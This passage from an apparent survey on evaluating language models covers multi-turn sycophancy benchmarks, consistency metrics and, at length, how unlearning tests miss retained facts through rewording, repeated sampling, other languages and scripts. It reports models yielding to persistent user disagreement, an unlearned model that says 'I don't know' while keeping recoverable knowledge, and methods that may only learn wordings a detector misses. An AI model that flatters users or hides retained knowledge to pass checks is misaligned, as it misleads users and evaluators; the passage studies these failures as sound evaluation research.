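Labellers can test a rewording by checking the right answer and several wrong ones against both the original question and the reworded one. If an answer is right for one and wrong for the other, the rewording changed the question. Awkward grammar can also affect consistency, even when the meaning is clear, as in "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". Hagström and colleagues found this effect in every model they tested. An evaluator can keep such items and report them separately.

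### Judging a stance over several turns

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which tests whether a model gives way to a user who keeps disagreeing. GPT-4o judges the model's stance in each of five turns. The researchers checked its judgments against human labels on 100 DeepSeek-V3 conversations per setting.

| Setting | What the model should do | Agreement | Kappa |
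|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Defend an assigned position | 98.4% | 0.917 |
| Stereotypes | Challenge a stereotype that the question takes for granted | 86.4% | 0.690 |
| False premises | Correct a false belief that the question takes for granted | 81.0% | 0.631 |

In a debate, the position is explicit, so the judge can compare each reply with it. In the other two settings, the model may answer without mentioning the false assumption, or correct it only gently. The matching rule must then specify whether leaving the assumption unchallenged counts as asserting it.

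If the judge were wrong on 19% of turns at random, about 65% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one wrong verdict. An isolated error in the middle of a conversation also makes the model appear to change its stance twice, once away from its position and once back. Hong, Byun and colleagues report the number of changes only for debates, because they consider changes in the other settings hard to interpret reliably.

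Even in debates, the judge's error rate on one model doesn't apply to another. If GPT-4o, the judge, misjudged 1.6% of turns at random, a model that never changed its stance would still appear to do so 0.13 times per debate. But the reported averages were only 0.08 for GPT-4o itself and 0.01 for o3-mini, compared with 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3. The judge probably makes most of its errors on models that do change their stance.

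The debate score also counts changes other than contradictions. The judge can label a reply "aligned", "neutral" or "against", but the score groups neutral replies with those against. A model that switches to a neutral summary therefore counts as having changed its stance, although it has contradicted nothing.

People also have trouble agreeing on how firmly a model commits to an answer. When Dutta and colleagues checked 138 responses, two raters agreed closely on which answer each response gave (kappa = 0.89) but much less on how committed it was (kappa = 0.37). The raters differed on how to treat responses that named an answer in the text but were marked in a separate field as declining to answer.

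### Contradiction by a changed qualifier

Suppose a model first says that corrosion was "the primary factor" in the closure of the Arden Bridge, and later that it was "one of several factors". Both can be true, since the primary factor can be one of several. But a listener would take the second statement to mean that corrosion did not stand out from the others. The pair counts as a contradiction only if the matching rule considers what a statement implies as well as what it literally says.

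| Earlier | Later | Literally | What a listener would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the primary factor" | "one of several factors" | compatible | no factor stood out |
| "most cables had corroded" | "some cables had corroded" | the later statement follows | fewer than half |
| "one of several factors" | "the only factor" | contradiction | contradiction |

Careful labellers can disagree about the first two rows without misreading them. A word-overlap score would be high because few words change, and an NLI model could reasonably return neutral or entailment. *RankJudge* also rewords the rest of the later statement, so a judge has to recall the earlier claim and compare its strength with that of the later one.

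Among the benchmark's seven kinds of flaw, judges had the most trouble with replies that failed to ask for a needed clarification and replies that were badly organized, not with self-contradictions. Judges did split on 94 of the 96 self-contradictions that passed the automatic checks, but to get credit a judge had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the flaw. Weaker judges often labelled a self-contradiction as evasion, so some of them may have noticed a problem and misnamed it.

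Mapping each answer to an option such as "only cause", "main cause", "one of several causes" or "not a cause" makes scoring easier. A program can then report changes in strength separately from outright contradictions. The scoring rule also has to allow the model to correct itself openly. *RankJudge* treats a change as acceptable if the assistant acknowledges what changed and why.

### Consistent and wrong

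A model can score perfectly on consistency while getting most answers wrong. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always picks the most common answer for a relation, such as the same city for every birthplace. It was 100% consistent and 23% accurate. For facts that BERT-large never got right in any wording, it still gave the same wrong answer on 48% of pairs of wordings.

Training a model for consistency can make it less accurate. When a smaller BERT model was trained only to give matching answers, its consistency rose from 58% to 81%, but its accuracy fell from 46% to 17%. Continuing the model's ordinary language training at the same time prevented the loss of accuracy.

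One remedy is to count a fact only if the model answers correctly in every wording. On the revised ParaRel, LLaMA 65B answered correctly for 75% of facts in the original wording but only 43% in all wordings. This measure requires reference answers, and it gets stricter as more wordings are added.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) found a related pattern in medicine. It measured whether ten models agreed with their own output when asked to evaluate it, which differs from the three measurements above. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after allowing for benchmark performance. This is an association across ten models and not evidence that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a reason not to choose a medical model by its consistency. Agreement between separate judges carries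 the same risk, since they can share an error.

A model should sometimes change its answer. Whenever a model reversed its answer, Dutta and colleagues asked the question again in two fresh conversations and kept the answer only if both agreed. Cases in which the model stuck to a false answer fell from 2 in 200 to none. But when the user's correction had been right, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh conversations left out the evidence as well as the pressure.

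## Effects on evaluations of unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training data, called the forget set. Developers use it to remove private data, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge, because retraining a large model without that material would cost too much. If a detector misses claims from the forget set that the model repeats in different words, the measured recurrence rate is too low and the unlearning method looks more effective than it is.

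Much of this research uses TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to remove what it learned about some of the authors, often 20. Because the authors don't exist, researchers can train a second model on only the remaining authors. This *retain model* shows how often a model without the knowledge gets the answers right, for example by guessing.

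### Reworded questions and reworded answers

"Paraphrase" refers to two problems in evaluations of unlearning. In the first, an evaluator rewords the question to see whether the model still gives the fact. Suppose an unlearned model no longer answers "Why did the Arden Bridge close in 2019?" but still answers "Tell me what shut the Arden Bridge in 2019." The unlearning has failed, and only a test with several wordings of the question would reveal it. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple rewording of the questions raised unlearned models' scores as much as tenfold.

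The model may also reword its *answer*. If the stored answer is "The Arden Bridge closed in 2019 because of corrosion" and the model replies "Rust", the evaluator has asked the right question but needs a detector that recognizes the reply. Asking more questions doesn't replace a better detector, but the evaluator still has to ask one that brings the fact back.

### How rewording passes for forgetting

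Unlearning methods often train a model to avoid the exact answers in the forget set. The model may then express the same facts in other words, which a word-overlap score partly misses. For example, a detector might find every verbatim repeat but only a fifth of the paraphrases, and make no false matches.

| Share of outputs | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the fact verbatim | 80% | 5% |
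| Repeat the fact in other words | 10% | 35% |
| True recurrence rate | 90% | 40% |
| Rate the detector reports | 82% | 12% |

The detector measures a fall of 70 percentage points, but the true fall is 50 points. The fact still appears in 40% of the model's outputs, more than three times the measured rate.

Unlearning also lowered the detector's sensitivity from 91% (82/90) to 30% (12/40). If the evaluator corrects the rate detected after unlearning using the sensitivity measured on the original model, the estimate is only 13%. Using the sensitivity measured on the unlearned model gives the true rate of 40%.

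Word overlap can also hide forgetting. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives one TOFU example of each error. In the first, the stored answer is that Carmen Montenegro mostly writes historical fiction, and the model answers with fantasy in an almost identical sentence. In the second, the stored answer is that Hsiao Yun-Hwa is part of the LGBTQ+ community, and the model gives the same answer in different words, then adds a remark about the author's influence on literature.

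| | Wrong genre | Correct identity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer repeat the fact? | no | yes |
| ROUGE-L, calculated from the printed sentences | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| NLI model | no match | match |
| LLM judge | no match | match |

ROUGE-L ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and cosine similarity barely separates them. The published ROUGE score for the answer with the wrong genre is even higher, at 0.8, perhaps because the full stored answer is longer than the printed one.

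The problem is smaller when the stored answer is a few words long. In MUSE-News, a benchmark based on news articles, one stored answer is "100 gigabytes". Reisizadeh and colleagues use ROUGE there and count only the share of the stored answer's words that appear in the output. This works reasonably well because nearly every word in the stored answer matters. Dorna and colleagues warn that the same score on TOFU's longer answers may mostly measure the sentence template.

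### Testing the metrics on models with known training

Dorna and colleagues tested whether metrics can tell models that know a set of facts from models that don't. They trained 60 small Llama models, half with facts about 20 TOFU authors and half without. To make the test harder, they varied the form of the training data. Some models in the first group learned the facts from reworded answers or biographies, while some in the second trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of celebrities.

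They then calculated each metric's AUROC for ranking models with the knowledge above models without it. Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the comparison in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* in May 2026, also with 30 models of each kind.

| Metric | Dorna and colleagues | Lee, Kim and Jo |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Probability of the stored answer | 0.82 | 0.82 |
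| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.79 means that ROUGE ranks about one in five pairs of models in the wrong order. With 30 models of each kind, the true value could plausibly be from 0.67 to 0.91, so small differences between metrics mean little.

Using paraphrases doesn't reliably improve a metric. Overlap scores improved on a paraphrased version of the data, but the probability of a paraphrased answer separated the models less well than the probability of the original. A model can have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to one wording of it.

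The truth ratio solves this by comparing the paraphrased correct answer with a wrong answer of similar structure. It divides the probability of the correct answer by the sum of the two probabilities. If a model gives "Corrosion forced the bridge to shut" a probability of 0.02 and "A flood forced the bridge to shut" a probability of 0.005, the ratio is 0.8. Another model may give both sentences probabilities fifty times lower and still have a ratio of 0.8. The wording affects both probabilities, so most of its effect cancels out.

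Neither comparison included an LLM judge, so judges have no comparable AUROC. The truth ratio also requires access to the model's probabilities and doesn't show what the model writes. To get a recurrence rate, an evaluator still has to match outputs with claims.

### Leakage over repeated samples

Most unlearning tests generate one answer per question by always taking the most probable next word. Deployed models usually choose among likely words at random, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. *Leak@k* is the expected score of the most revealing answer among *k* samples. If the detector gives only "match" or "no match", *leak@k* is the chance that at least one of the *k* answers matches.

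Reisizadeh and colleagues generate 200 answers to each question and use them to estimate this chance. If *c* of *n* answers match, the estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If 2 of 200 answers match, the estimate is 1% for one sample and 87% for 128 samples.

The table gives results for TOFU. An NLI model checked whether each answer entailed the stored one. NPO (negative preference optimization), LoUK and RULE are unlearning methods, and Reisizadeh and colleagues developed RULE.

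| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retain model | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Repeated sampling reveals more knowledge retained after NPO, but much less than the rise to 74.5% suggests, because the retain model reaches 62.2% without ever having seen the facts. Some of the retain model's matches are probably lucky guesses, since a model that samples many book genres will eventually name the right one. Others may be false matches, which accumulate over many samples. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between the retain model and the original that remains after unlearning. For NPO, this share is 31% with one sample and 47% with 128.

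The original model's 28.8% is surprisingly low, since it was trained on these facts. Either it learned many of them poorly or the NLI model missed many correct answers. A stored TOFU answer is a full sentence, and under strict entailment an output that leaves out one detail should fail. But the NLI model doesn't always reject such outputs. In one published example, it accepted an answer about an author's books on leadership that left out their focus on organizational effectiveness.

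RULE's low rate also needs a final test with a different detector from the one used in training. The method samples answers during training, uses a metric to find the ones that leak, and trains the model to avoid them. If the same NLI model selects those answers and later scores the result, the unlearned model may only have learned wordings that the NLI model misses.

A rate far below the retain model's isn't necessarily better either. A model that never guesses the right genre behaves differently from one that never saw the facts, and the difference can reveal what its developers removed. Dorna and colleagues found a clear case in GradDiff, a method that raises the model's error on the forget set while training it on other data. On a scale where 1 means no sign of memorization, GradDiff scored 0.97 and the retain model only 0.31. GradDiff ranked first of eight methods on forgetting and general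 usefulness alone, but last when the ranking also considered how closely each model resembled the retain model on privacy tests.

### Changing the language of the question

Asking in another language is an extreme form of rewording. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) trained models on TOFU facts in one language, made them unlearn the facts in that language, and tested them in 173 other combinations of language and script. They measured removal by how far the probability of the stored answer fell, with 0% as the level before unlearning and 100% as the retain model's level.

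| Method | Removed in the training language | Average removed in other languages | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

A model may still give an answer it has unlearned when the question is written in a different script. In one example, the model unlearned a fact from questions in Hindi written with Latin letters. The probability of the stored answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in the usual Hindi script. The stored answer was in the usual Hindi script both times, so the difference came from the script of the question.

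These probabilities share the weakness of any test based on one stored wording, because a model may become more likely to state the fact in another way. Skow and colleagues therefore also had an LLM judge, Qwen3.5-27B, score written answers in smaller sets of languages. The judge uses fact grading, with the labels absent, partial and full. *Full leakage* means the output discloses every fact completely, and *any disclosure* means it discloses at least part of one.

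One person checked 192 facts from 120 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The judge and a second LLM judge had disagreed on half of the answers.

| Label | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Absent, partial or full, for each fact | 81.8% | 0.64 |
| Full leakage | 94.7% | 0.86 |
| Any disclosure | 88.6% | 0.77 |

This supports using the judge for full leakage, where its rate was about 4 points below the person's. For any disclosure, its rate was 11 points lower, an error larger than some of the differences it was used to measure. For example, choosing the unlearning languages more carefully lowered the rate of any disclosure in a Qwen model from 50.9% to 48.1%. The bias would mostly cancel out of this comparison if the judge missed the same share of disclosures in both cases, but the check did not establish that. The checked answers also came from a smaller Llama model than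 the ones in the main results, and the agreement figures are not broken down by language. A kappa of 0.86 is therefore weak evidence of the judge's accuracy in Nepali or Hausa.

The judge separately flags unreadable output, which rarely discloses anything and so can lower measured leakage. Averaged over nine models, unlearning only in English left full leakage at 55.3%, with 3.1% of outputs unreadable. Unlearning in all six languages in which the models had learned the facts reduced full leakage to 13.7% but raised unreadable output to 16.9%. Even if every additional unreadable output would otherwise have leaked, the increase would explain only about a third of the fall in leakage.

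### Mean or worst case

After asking a question in several ways, an evaluator can report the average leakage rate or the highest. Suppose one of ten wordings always gets the model to state the fact and the other nine never do. The average is 10%, which estimates how often an ordinary user would see the fact if all ten wordings were equally common. The worst case is 100%, which is more relevant if the fact is a home address and someone is looking for it.

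The average can also hide a leak when a method suppresses too much elsewhere. In the multilingual test, GradDiff removed 110.5% of the access on average because it pushed many languages below the retain model's level, but its worst language kept 26.2%. The average can also hide leaks that appear only with repeated sampling. When NPO's model always chose the most probable word, it leaked on 19% of the TOFU questions. With random sampling, those questions leaked in only 62% of samples, while the questions that had seemed safe leaked in about 11%. The overall average rose only to 20.5%, although many more questions could now produce a leak.

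The worst case rises with every additional rewording, partly because the detector can make a false match on each one. An evaluator should therefore fix the number of rewordings in advance and run them all on the retain model as well. Reporting the average alongside the worst case shows whether the leak depends on one unusual wording.

Some wordings are easier for a model even before unlearning. In the multilingual study, questions with a changed modal verb, such as "can" or "could", left the correct answer most accessible after unlearning, ranking above other types of rewording in 67.6% of comparisons. But that figure was 77.7% before unlearning, so the result doesn't show that unlearning is especially ineffective for modal verbs. Questions that rearranged main and subordinate clauses are more likely to reveal a real weakness, because their figure rose from 54.5% to 58.8%.

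### Checking that rewordings ask the same thing

A reworded question is a fair test of unlearning only if it has the same answer as the original. Embedding similarity is a poor way to check this. If the original is "When did the Arden Bridge close?", then "When did the Arden Bridge open?" may score higher than "What year did corrosion shut the crossing at Arden?" A similarity cutoff could then keep the question about the opening and discard the correct rewording. If the model didn't give the closing date when asked about the opening, it would seem to have forgotten it.

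Skow and colleagues translated questions and answers back into English and compared them with the originals, partly by embedding similarity. The median similarity was 0.955, but a translation with a single changed date could easily score that high. They used the score mainly to find languages with generally poor translations, which is reasonable, and combined it with other checks. For individual questions, checking by hand is safer.

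Low similarity is also weak evidence that two questions are about different facts. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used a similarity cutoff of 0.8 to check that the questions about claims to be removed did not overlap with questions from other papers. No paper reached the cutoff, and the average highest similarity was about 0.53. An evaluator can test such a cutoff by scoring pairs of questions known to be about the same claim. If many pairs score below 0.8, the cutoff would miss real overlap.

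### Removing claims from retracted papers

Paul and colleagues tested whether unlearning removes a scientific claim or only the answers to particular questions about it. One of their datasets has 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. For each claim, GPT-5 wrote multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions, as well as assertion–reason questions, which ask whether a given reason explains a statement. The researchers divided the questions into two sets, applied unlearning to one and tested the model on both.

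The table shows exact-match accuracy before and after unlearning. NPO+RT is NPO with additional training to preserve other knowledge. The last column covers claims that the model should keep, which come from papers that the retracted ones cite.

| Model and method | Set unlearned | Unlearned questions | Other questions, same claims | Claims to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, GradDiff | first | 88% → 45% | 85% → 78% | 87% → 86% |
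| OLMo, GradDiff | second | 85% → 44% | 88% → 55% | 87% → 68% |
| Llama, GradDiff | first | 85% → 68% | 76% → 75% | 84% → 85% |
| Llama, NPO+RT | first | 85% → 33% | 76% → 13% | 84% → 66% |

The first row supports the paper's conclusion that unlearning mostly suppresses the trained questions, since accuracy fell by 43 points on those but by only 6 on other questions about the same claims. But the conclusion is too broad. When GradDiff unlearned the second set, accuracy on the first fell by 33 points, and NPO+RT lowered Llama's accuracy more on the other questions than on the trained ones. In both cases, accuracy also fell on claims the models should have kept, so some of the apparent transfer is probably general damage.

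A very low score doesn't prove that a model has forgotten the material. After NPO+RT was applied to Llama to unlearn the second set, accuracy on that set fell to 1.8%, far below what guessing should achieve on these formats. The model may have stopped giving valid answers, or it may have avoided the correct ones, which would require some remaining knowledge of them.

High scores don't prove that a model remembers the paper either, because a model with enough background knowledge can work out some answers without having seen the paper. TOFU's retain model provides a baseline for such answers, but no similar baseline exists here because the claims were part of the original training data.

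Closed questions also don't distinguish between asserting a retracted claim and mentioning it. For example, the answer "A 2015 paper reported this effect, but the journal retracted it" mentions the claim without asserting it. A developer who wants to stop the spread of bad science should welcome that answer, but one who wants to erase every trace of the claim would count it as a failure. The matching rule for free-text answers therefore needs to specify how to treat a claim the model reports as retracted.

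### When no recurrence appears

If an evaluator finds no recurrence of an unlearned fact in 200 independent outputs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, someone who asks 128 times has an 86% chance of seeing the fact at least once. The result also covers only the questions and languages in the test and the wordings the detector recognizes. People who try to extract the fact may use kinds of prompts the test didn't include.

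The knowledge may also remain inside a model that never states it. Lee, Kim and Jo test for this with *activation patching*. They copy the unlearned model's internal state at one layer into the original model, then check whether the original can still predict the missing fact. They repeat this with the retain model's internal state and compare the two drops in probability. The resulting score is 0 if the fact is fully recoverable and 1 if it is as absent as in the retain model.

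This method separated the models that had the knowledge from those that didn't better than any other metric tested, with an AUROC of 0.97. It also gave sensible intermediate results, such as a score of 0.50 for a small Llama model trained without half of the forget set.

One model in the study had learned to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. It scored 0.08 overall, so most of the knowledge remained recoverable. The score was 0.62 for yes-or-no answers, but 0.03 for people's names and 0.04 for book titles. A detector could correctly find no recurrence in this model's "I don't know" answers, but that result would be no evidence that the model had forgotten the names and titles.

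Further training can bring such facts back quickly. After one pass over the forget set, ROUGE scores rose much faster in unlearned models than in the retain model, which was learning the facts for the first time. Patching requires access to the model's internal state, and so far Lee, Kim and Jo have tested it only on TOFU. An evaluator who can only read outputs can report how often the claim recurred under the tested conditions, but cannot establish that the model has lost the knowledge.
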